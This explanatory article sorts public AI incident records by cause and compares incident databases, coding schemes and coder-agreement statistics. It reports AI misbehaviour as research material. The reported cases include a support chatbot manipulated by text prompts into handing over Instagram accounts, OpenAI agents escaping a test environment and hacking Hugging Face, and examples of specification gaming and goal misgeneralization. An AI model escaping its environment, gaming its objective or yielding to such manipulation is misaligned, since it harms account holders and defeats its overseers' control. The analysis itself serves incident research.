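# Sorting real AI incidents by cause: users, specifications or generalization

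## The three causes and how an incident becomes a record

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Public databases now list thousands of incidents, and people who study them usually want to know what went wrong. The causes fall into three broad groups. A person may have used the system carelessly or to do harm. The developer may have given it the wrong objective or instructions. Or the system may have behaved in a new situation in a way that nobody expected from its training. These causes need different remedies. Tighter control of users, for example, does little about a badly chosen objective. The share of incidents in each group can therefore help decide where safety effort should go, if people can sort the incidents reliably.

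A case from spring 2026 shows the difficulty. Meta had put an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to automate customer service and account recovery, and hackers used it to take over Instagram accounts. An attacker could use basic text prompts to get the assistant to link someone's account to a new email address, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study that compares AI incidents with companies' securities filings. The stolen accounts included those of ordinary users and the retailer Sephora, as well as the former Obama White House account. Pro-Iranian messages appeared on some accounts, and others were put up for sale.

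A prosecutor would blame the hackers. Someone reviewing the product might blame Meta's instructions, because the assistant was meant to get people back into their accounts and did so. An engineer who had seen the assistant handle honest requests correctly might say it failed on a kind of request nobody had trained or tested it for. Deciding between the last two explanations would require the assistant's instructions and Meta's test results.

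### Three causes and a remainder

The user is the cause when a person deliberately uses an AI system against others (malicious use) or does harm unintentionally, for instance by passing on an output unchecked (careless use). The test is whether a well-meaning user would have avoided the harm. In the Instagram takeovers, such a user clearly would have, since an honest customer does not ask for somebody else's account. The test is harder to apply to carelessness because careless users mean well too. It only works if "well-meaning" includes ordinary care, and people disagree about how much care is ordinary. In April 2026, for example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. Anyone who expects lawyers to check their citations will call that careless use, but *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*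 (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives a fabricated legal authority that reaches a court as its example of a system failure.

In a specification failure, the system did what its objective, training signal or instructions rewarded or asked for, but that was the wrong thing to do. A developer chooses the objective and the training signal, while the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or workflow, often writes the instructions. If Meta told its assistant to restore access to anyone with a plausible story about a lost account, the takeovers were a specification failure, regardless of what the hackers intended.

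If the objective, signal and instructions did not favour the behaviour, and the situation was unlike those in training and testing, the incident is a generalization failure. The specification was adequate in the conditions the developer trained and tested for, but the system did something unintended outside them. Outsiders seldom know what the training and tests covered, so specification and generalization failures are hard to tell apart on public evidence.

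Some incidents fit none of the three causes. In 2024 Florida police reportedly arrested a commercial crabber after an allegedly false facial recognition match. A face-matching system returns likely candidates, some of them wrong, and its makers can measure the error rate in advance. An arrest based on such a match can be a deployment failure, meaning harm that comes from putting a working system in an unsuitable setting or overseeing it badly. This is close to careless use, but the cause is careless use if an officer ignored a rule to corroborate matches, and bad deployment if the department had no such rule. The Instagram case could also be read as a deployment failure, since Meta let a chatbot change who controlled an account.

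Even this remaining category does not cover every incident. In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible two-toned image to the app's Stories feature, and Snap attributed it to a software glitch. An ordinary bug counts as a deployment failure only if the term is read loosely.

The answer to more than one question can also be "yes". A coder who asks about the user first and stops at that "yes" will classify the Instagram takeovers as malicious use without examining the assistant's instructions. If the coder asks every question, they may find two causes as well as a deployment failure. When coders stop at the first "yes", the order of the questions therefore changes the totals, and starting with the user attributes more incidents to users.

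### Where the division comes from

For some years, writers on AI risk sorted it into misuse and accident. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They added structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who use it, which can lead to harm without ill will or malfunction. Their objection applies to any incident list that records only the proximate cause, the one closest to the harm. Deployment failure covers the part of structure that lies inside a single organisation, so it excludes arms races between states, for example.

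Accidents then split by whether the objective was at fault. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, discusses systems that satisfied an objective as written without doing what its designers intended. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, because training had never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". In both experiments the researchers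 knew the exact reward and could rerun the task, but someone working from a news report can do neither.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for much more capable future systems, sorts risks into four categories. Misuse is harm that a user asks for. Misalignment is harm that the system does knowingly, against its developer's intent, and both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can lead to it. Mistakes are harms that the system does not know it is causing. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. The scheme is awkward to apply to past incidents because whoever classifies them has to judge what the system knew to separate misalignment from mistakes, and incident reports rarely contain evidence of that.

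The people who run incident databases use yet another set of categories. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, distinguished accidents (unintentional harm), misuse (intentional harm) and security incidents, in which the AI system is itself the target. In McGregor's account, misuse becomes a security matter once guardrails exist, because if a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, somebody has got past a defence. The same act by the same user can therefore change category because a company adopted a rule. Atherton and McGregor accordingly treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping lenses and tell editors that they are not mutually exclusive types. Their example of a security incident is a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into transferring control of an account.

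### From event to database entry

An incident has to reach a database before anyone can argue about its cause. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters an incident must pass. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach someone who will report it. A database must pick up the report, and the report must fit that database's definition. Dramatic cases in English get through more easily than slow and diffuse ones. The recognition step matters most for cause, because calling a harm an AI failure already implies something about why it happened, and a victim or journalist has usually done that long before a coder classifies the incident.

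Three public collections supply much of the data. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that all three have a separate entry for each reported incident, linked to its source. They differ in what they count and in how much of the editing humans do.

**The AI Incident Database (AIID)** grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet. McGregor recalls that the word "incident" was chosen because "accident" and "failure" would have excluded intended harms, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events. The database covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. It uses the word "alleged" because the editors do not adjudicate the claims. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, but 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the spring of 2026.

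Human editors then turn reports into incidents. An incident is the editors' short, numbered account of an event, and many reports may support it. Editors add a later lawsuit over the same event to the existing entry. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to confirm that there was a specific event, that they can identify an AI system, that the system was causally involved, that harm or credible near harm followed, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge causal involvement, they suggest a but-for test, in which editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A deepfake scam and a runaway robot both pass this test, so it establishes that AI was a cause but not what kind of cause. An event usually counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, the event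 qualifies, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually does not.

Sources define the fields of an incident entry differently. The AIID defines a deployer as anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, so its entry on the Instagram takeovers lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the definition in the EU's AI Act and list only Meta. A researcher who used the deployer field to decide who was at fault would get a different answer from each source. The dates also differ, with Allmendinger and colleagues putting the start of the harm at 17 April 2026, while Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives 31 May.

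Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm stopped, and an editor could reasonably record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. That choice alone could substantially change the share of incidents assigned to any given cause.

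Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID in the spring of 2026. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, after 148 additions in three months.

**The AIAAIC Repository** (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. AIAAIC now presents it as an independent public-interest initiative, keeps the entries in an open spreadsheet and accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes publicly known as some kind of loss, disruption or crisis, and that causes or could cause harm. Publicity is thus part of the definition, which fits the project's original focus on reputation. The repository also covers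 controversies and automation that doesn't involve AI, so its scope is wider than the AIID's.

**The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and is mostly automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary and details from three of the articles, and checks whether the event matches one already on the list.

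The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed as a hazard the case of an Argentine teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack before police raided the family home. But the AIID could classify the same event as a near-harm incident if the intervention came from outside the system.

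Automation also introduces errors. The pipeline collects articles for four days after an event, and later coverage is likely to produce a new entry, so a long-running story can become several incidents. The pipeline can also combine separate events into one entry. An entry from 4 September 2026 covers both a copyright lawsuit over news articles used as training data and an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. No single cause fits both. The entry's machine-written explanation describes the agents' unauthorised posting on outside websites as "a misuse or malfunction of the AI system", but sorting by cause requires separating misuse from malfunction.

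By mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues looked in the spring, 5,312 of the 14,530 entries, more than a third, were hazards, meaning they recorded no actual harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the three collections in September 2026. They removed OECD entries without actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 distinct incidents since the start of 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872. Given the size of the AIID, this implies that AIAAIC holds more than a thousand incidents that the AIID lacks. The other 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, so anyone sorting the pool by cause is mostly sorting news that language models selected, whereas the AIID contains incidents that a fairly small group of volunteers submitted and a few editors accepted.

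### Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers sort incidents by having coders, who may be people or language models, label each record under a coding scheme, a written set of categories and rules. If two coders working separately often name different causes for the same incident, the totals mean little. The plain percentage of matching labels is too generous a measure, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

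kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders label each of 100 incidents as caused by the user or by something else. They agree on 80, and each coder chooses "user" 60 times.

| | Coder B: user | Coder B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: user | 50 | 10 | 60 |
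| Coder A: something else | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the coders had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "user" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and "something else" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the coders again agree on 80 incidents but each says "user" 90 times, all 80 matches are on "user", and they never agree that an incident had another cause. Chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. A database in which one cause dominates can show high raw agreement even when its coders have no shared understanding of the rarer causes.

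Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with more than two coders and with missing labels. By the usual thresholds, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The coders in the table agree on four incidents out of five, but their alpha is about 0.59, which is below the lower threshold. The bands that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977 are more lenient, and the same coders' agreement would count as "moderate" under them.

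Allmendinger and colleagues applied those bands to their own coders, two language models of different sizes. Even with a detailed codebook, the models agreed less on who deployed the system (kappa of 0.66 to 0.84 across three runs) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90). Compared with a human coder on 100 incidents, the larger model reached 0.92 across the labels. That human check matters because both coders were Claude models from Anthropic, and when two related models make the same error, kappa rises just as it does when they agree on a correct label.

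## How coding schemes record cause

Coders can count a cause only if their scheme has a category for it. Coders use at least five schemes to record the causes of public incidents, but none has separate categories for malicious use, specification failure and generalization failure. Their designers were asking other questions, such as whether anybody expected the harm or which technical fault caused it. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these schemes covers the whole database.

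### Intent and expectation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, included a field for the "probable level of intent" in the first version of its coding scheme. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines the options. Coders choose "accident" if the harm arose, or very probably arose, because the system acted unexpectedly. They choose "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as expected by at least one person or organisation responsible for it. They choose "unclear" if the evidence is contradictory or too thin.

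The label depends on whether the responsible party expected the result, even if it wished no one harm. If a retailer knows that its scheduling software will give staff erratic hours and uses it anyway, the incident gets the same label as a deepfake fraud. The label also depends on who counts as responsible, which the scheme ties to operational control of the system. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant expected that result, but a coder who thinks that only Meta controlled the assistant would have to call the takeovers an accident.

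The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from published sources, has three fields. Its authors designed it to sort risks that people had written about, and Simon Mylius later used it to label incidents automatically. The definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page therefore concern how a source presents a risk:

- Entity is the main cause, which can be AI, human or other.
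- Intent is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

The label "AI, unintentional" covers both specification and generalization failures. The robot arm with the faulty reward and the game agent with the correct reward would both get it, because each system's own actions produced a result its designers did not expect. The timing label does not separate them either, because a bad objective is set before deployment but the harm normally comes afterwards. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 958 are "post-deployment".

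The "human" label is just as broad. Its definition covers choosing poor training data, deliberately designing a malicious system and using a system improperly, so a negligent developer and a swindler fall into the same category. Coders can separate those two with the intent field, but "human, unintentional" still groups the negligent developer with a careless user and an organisation that installed a well-built system in the wrong place.

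A specification failure can also be coded under either entity. If a developer trains a model on bad data, a coder may pick "human" because of the developer's choice or "AI" because of the model's output. Malicious use has the same problem, because the definition of "AI" includes generating harmful content, as a deepfake tool does for a fraudster. This ambiguity seems to affect coding in practice. The AI Incident Database has 416 intentional incidents but only 281 with a human cause. Even if every human-caused incident was intentional, at least 127 intentional ones must have AI as their main cause.

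The same repository has a second taxonomy, which sorts risks by domain. Its domain for malicious actors and misuse matches malicious use much better than anything in the causal fields. A subdomain on overreliance and unsafe use comes close to careless use. But the taxonomy is no better at separating the other two causes. A single subdomain, for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, includes both reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) and goal misgeneralization as examples of how such behaviour arises.

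### Technical faults

Another field in CSET's first scheme, "causative factors within AI system", comes closest to the distinction between specification and generalization. Coders choose "specification" if the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. They choose "robustness" if it operated unsafely because of features of, or changes in, its environment or inputs, and "assurance" if nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it was running.

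These definitions overlap. CSET's "specification" covers any gap between what designers wanted and what the system did, regardless of what they asked for or rewarded, so it fits almost any malfunction. The game agent fits "specification" because it didn't get the coin as its designers wanted, and "robustness" because they had moved the coin. Coders could choose both, and the scheme's 100 incidents have 118 entries in this field. "Robustness" also includes inputs that an attacker wrote, so coders can count malicious use as a technical weakness.

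The AI Incident Database's current *List of taxonomies* omits this version but includes CSET's later scheme, CSETv1, which focuses on harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover topics such as the sector, the system's autonomy, the basis of any unequal treatment and whether the event was a test.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is also on the list and covers technical causes. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes how annotators work backwards from news reports that rarely contain technical detail. They first identify the system's goal, such as translation, which is usually obvious. They then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and combine those records with expert knowledge to infer what technology the system used. They infer what failed from the goal and the technology. Annotators attach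 a passage from the coverage to each label and can explain their reasoning. They can also create new labels, because the scheme has no fixed set of labels.

Each label is either "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a potential one "probably" did. "Known" therefore describes the annotator's confidence and does not require an investigation to have established the cause. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor report on, just over half of the labels were only potential, although the annotators were researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise. Using old labels to guide new ones is also risky, because an early wrong guess about translation systems could influence the labels on later translation incidents.

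GMF does have a label for generalization failures, and it is the most common of the known technical failures. The AI Incident Database gives these counts for the five most common labels of each kind:

| Known technical failure | Incidents | Potential technical failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
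| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these labels is for a misaligned objective, so any such label would apply to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and 15 as a potential one.

The label counts do not establish that generalization failures are more common in the world than wrong objectives. Incidents in the first batch had an average of 3.78 failure labels each, so "Generalization Failure" can appear beside a label for a problem with the developer's data. Reporters can also see that a car missed a stop sign, but the objective it was trained on is seldom public. Paeth and colleagues, who counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024, add that the scheme covers only technical failures. It excludes deepfakes and other malicious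 uses, as well as harms from systems that worked properly, so the counts cannot be compared with the number of incidents that users caused.

### People and stages

A later CSET scheme for recording cause includes people as well as technology. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on a review that traced the events from an AI system's deployment to the harm in more than 200 incidents. Hoffmann developed six mechanisms from the recurring patterns and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents. An incident can have more than one mechanism.

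Three of the mechanisms are intentional. Harm by design means the developer built the system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people. In AI misuse, a user causes harm with a system in a way its developer did not intend. Attacks on AI systems are cyberattacks, including prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards. All three can involve malicious use, but they call for action against different people. An outsider who sees a deepfake often cannot tell whether somebody misused an ordinary image generator or used a tool built to make deepfakes, and Hoffmann could not decide between misuse and harm by design for 48 of the 200 incidents.

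The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm. An AI failure is any error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output, whether or not the objective was at fault, so the scheme again groups specification failures with generalization failures. Hoffmann also counts wrongful arrests after faulty face matches as AI failures, although the arrest of the Florida crabber could equally be a deployment failure. Oversight fails when the people checking a system do not correct it. For example, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid.

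Integration harm comes from using a working system in an unsuitable setting, which is very close to deployment failure. One of Hoffmann's examples is a Starbucks program that scheduled shifts according to predicted customer numbers. Staff got changing hours at short notice because the program prioritised cost savings over their need for a predictable schedule. This could just as well be a specification failure, because the program followed an objective that left out that need.

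Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of obvious risks. The scheme has only two categories, however, so Hoffmann presumes that a harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable when companies keep their deliberations private, but it means that a harm a company knowingly accepted will usually be recorded as unintentional.

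A scheme for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, sorts failures by the stage at which they arise. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, started from an existing list of engineering failures and added others as they read 499 incidents. They ended up with 14 failure modes:

- Design: problematic collection or use of data, poor training data, and the resources the system consumes.
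- Development and evaluation: hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), lack of common sense, failed safety guardrails, output that breaks the norms of its context, and weakness against adversarial prompts.
- Release: poor information about what the model can do, and uses that the developer should have anticipated but didn't.
- Use: malicious use, improper use, undisclosed or unwelcome use, and contested use.

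Improper use is the category closest to careless use in any of the schemes. It applies when someone gives AI a task that needs professional training or must meet industry standards, and does not review the result properly. Contested use covers disputes over whether anyone used AI, such as a false accusation of cheating. It does not correspond to any of the three causes.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, coders mark every failure mode that applies. When AI-generated falsehoods such as invented citations appear in court, they mark both hallucination and improper use, reasoning that the harm needed both. Because coders don't have to pick a single cause, the order in which they consider the causes doesn't matter. But the scheme defines a failure mode as the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm, and the user is usually the last to act. A coder who follows that definition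 strictly may leave out an earlier fault in the model. The hallucination label also explains little about why the model went wrong. The model may have invented a case because training rewarded confident answers, which would be a specification failure, or because the question was unlike anything in training, which would be a generalization failure.

### Matching the schemes to the causes

The table shows the closest category in each scheme. "In part" marks a category that covers only some cases of the cause.

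| Scheme | Malicious use | Specification failure | Generalization failure | Deployment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET first scheme: intent | Deliberate or expected | Accident, or deliberate or expected | Accident | Accident, or deliberate or expected |
| CSET first scheme: causative factors | No counterpart | Specification | Robustness or specification | Assurance (in part) |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | No counterpart | None among the most common labels | Generalization Failure | No counterpart |
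| MIT causal taxonomy | Human or AI, intentional | Human or AI, unintentional | AI, unintentional | Human, unintentional |
| CSET six mechanisms | Harm by design, AI misuse, attacks on AI systems | AI failures or integration harm | AI failures | Integration harm, failures of human oversight |
| Generative AI failure modes | Malicious use | Poor training data (in part) | No counterpart | Unanticipated use (in part) |

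Malicious use is the easiest cause to identify from a scheme's categories, provided the scheme includes human causes. No scheme in the table has separate categories for specification failures and generalization failures without overlap or a gap. Combining results from several schemes would not fix this, because splitting a category such as "AI failures" requires going back to the incidents.

### One arrest under every scheme

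In Incident 72 of the AI Incident Database, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. According to news reports, Arabic has many dialects and is particularly hard for machine translation.

Pittaras and McGregor use this case to demonstrate GMF. They attribute the system's failure to its training data, using the labels "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data", and include no label for the police.

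The arrest is an accident under the definitions in CSET's first scheme, because nobody responsible for the software expected that translation. A coder who focuses on the dialects would choose "robustness" as the causative factor, while one who reasons that Facebook wanted accurate translations could choose "specification". In the MIT taxonomy, the most likely labels are "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". But a coder who accepts the GMF diagnosis could reasonably choose "human", because the taxonomy lists poor training data as an example of a human cause.

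Under the six mechanisms, the mistranslation is an AI failure, and the officers' decision to act on it without an adequate check is also recorded, as a failure of human oversight. Li and colleagues' scheme would apply only if a coder counts a translation model as generative AI. If so, "hallucination" fits the false translation, and "improper use" fits the officers' reliance on it for work that calls for a trained translator.

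Someone who read only the GMF labels would conclude that Facebook needed more Arabic training data. The "improper use" label points instead to a rule requiring police to have an Arabic speaker read a post before they arrest its author.

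## What the databases show when incidents are coded

The choice of coding scheme can change the recorded cause of one arrest as well as the totals for hundreds of incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attributed 17% of their incidents to malicious use, while Li and colleagues found it in 40% of theirs. In Hoffmann's sample, errors by AI systems were the most common cause. All three studies used the same few public collections, but they selected different kinds of incident and distinguished users from developers differently.

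### Samples coded by people

Of these researchers, only Hoffmann used a random sample, drawing 200 incidents from the just over 1,200 then in the AIID. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 (45%), far more than any other mechanism. Because the sample was random, we can estimate that the share in the whole database was probably between 38% and 51%. That range accounts for sampling error but not for labelling errors.

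In addition to the confirmed cases of misuse and of harm by design, there were 48 incidents (24%) that Hoffmann could not assign to one or the other. Sorted by the three causes, all 48 are malicious use, because in either case somebody used an AI system against other people. Hoffmann still concludes that unintentional mechanisms caused most of the incidents.

Li and colleagues did not need to sample. They went through the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and kept every incident in which they judged a generative system to be at fault, 499 in all. They left out the OECD's monitor because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two of the authors practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. They marked every failure mode that applied:

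| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use 80, improper use 23, contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56, breach of contextual norms 36, weakness against adversarial prompts 19, failed guardrails 13, lack of common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection or use 86, poor training data 25, resource demands 3 |
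| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6, poor information about the model 3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that problems of use caused most incidents (60%). This category covers more than malicious or careless use. Its 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use include students who cheated with AI and disputes over AI-generated work that replaced human artists. Some of these users broke a rule, and others only annoyed an audience. Without these 80 cases and the contested cases, the users' share is between 40% and 44%, depending on how often malicious and improper use occurred together.

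Jiao and colleagues studied incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly came to harm or was at credible risk of it. They collected 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. After a pilot round, two team members coded each incident independently and then agreed on a label. They gave each incident one primary failure mode, the one closest to the harm.

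The largest group, with 779 incidents (59%), covers how organisations deploy and govern AI and design products around it. Of these, 398 are violations of contextual norms, such as Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another 227 involve breaches of rules or regulations. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked for them to be deleted. A further 146 are labelled "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which covers both users trusting a chatbot too much and developers making it seem too human. Jiao and colleagues gave this label to the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona.

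Misuse accounts for 297 incidents (22%), including 228 of malicious use. Technical failures account for 196 (15%), mostly general unreliability (128) and hallucination (47). The remaining 59 (4%) concern privacy and data handling. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional because agreement between their coders was barely high enough to support tentative conclusions.

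*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 AIAAIC incidents from 2023 and 2024 with privacy or ethics labels. Two researchers coded the incidents and could give each one several causes. Organisations' policies and decisions contributed to 117 incidents (58%), most often because a company had not told people what it was doing with their data or asked for their consent. Human causes contributed to 69 (34%), technical faults to 25 (12%), developers' choices to 10 (5%) and governments to 8 (4%). For 15 incidents (7%), the record gave no cause.

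The human group is a poor measure of malicious and careless use. It includes deepfake harassment and people who trusted a faulty face match, but also public distrust of AI. In one such case, nobody used an AI system badly, but opposition from more than 56,000 parents delayed South Korea's plan for AI-powered textbooks.

The sample also depended on how AIAAIC had labelled its entries. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 other reports from the same period, chosen at random, and 12 also met their definition of a privacy or ethics incident. At that rate, about 250 of the roughly 410 reports they had left out would have qualified, more than the whole sample. They judged that the extra reports showed the same patterns as the sample, but 20 reports are too few to show that the proportions were the same.

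### Counts made by language models

Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify 639 incidents in 2024 by what harm occurred, where it originated and whom it affected. Li and colleagues, who compare these results with their own, report that most of the harms were not malicious and that the vast majority fell on the person using the system. In Li and colleagues' own set, most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes.

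The largest automated count is the AI Incident Tracker, which labels the whole AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. The software sends all the news reports linked to an incident to a language model, which summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns labels from both MIT taxonomies. The model then rates the severity of each harm in a second request. The software stores a short justification for every label and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information.

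In the second request, the model sees only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the news reports led to errors. But the cause labels come from the first request, in which the model reads the reports themselves, so a journalist who blames a company or a user may influence the label.

Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In June 2026 the pipeline used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The model had to choose a single category from each taxonomy, even when several applied. The project tested possible replacements for the model on ten incidents and planned to relabel the whole database with a better model and revised instructions.

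The oldest of the tracker's three sets of results covers the 988 labelled incidents on the AI Incident Database's website. Of these, 560 (57%) are unintentional and 416 (42%) are intentional. The largest risk domain is malicious actors and misuse, with 283 incidents (29%), followed by system safety, failures and limitations, with 261 (26%). Discrimination and toxicity account for 219.

A later version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, classifies 51% of incidents as intentional. Malicious actors account for 35% of incidents overall and 57% of those reported in 2025, and system failures account for 22%. The malicious-actors domain contains 426 incidents, which implies a total of about 1,200. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. About half are intentional, and malicious actors are still the largest domain.

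The rise from 42% to 51% is hard to interpret. If the labels on the first 988 incidents had stayed the same, almost nine in ten of the roughly 230 incidents added in between would have to be labelled intentional. That is possible, given how many recent reports concern scams and deepfakes, but a change of model or instructions could also have changed the labels on some older incidents.

The yearly figures avoid part of this problem because they compare incidents from different years using one set of labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the shares of incidents that were intentional and that were caused by people both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew each year.

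A falling share does not mean that systems failed less often. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. For example, a database might receive 20 reports of malicious use and 60 reports of other incidents in one year. If reports of malicious use then rise eightfold to 160 and the others stay at 60, the share of other incidents falls from 75% to 27%.

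### Why the answers differ

Li and colleagues think their results differ from those of Velázquez and colleagues because generative AI does harm in different ways from older systems. Their data partly support this. Hallucination was a common failure among systems that produce text, but malicious use was the most common one for images, audio, video and mixed output, which make up 280 of the 499 incidents. A sample with more self-driving cars and face-matching systems would contain fewer impersonations.

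The date of the sample probably matters as well. The tracker covers every kind of AI, and its incidents have gone from mostly unintentional to about half intentional. Booth reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than all three combined. Image, voice and video generators now account for about half of the reports in the tracker. Two researchers who applied the same coding rules to the whole AIID, one in 2022 and the other in 2026, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about users.

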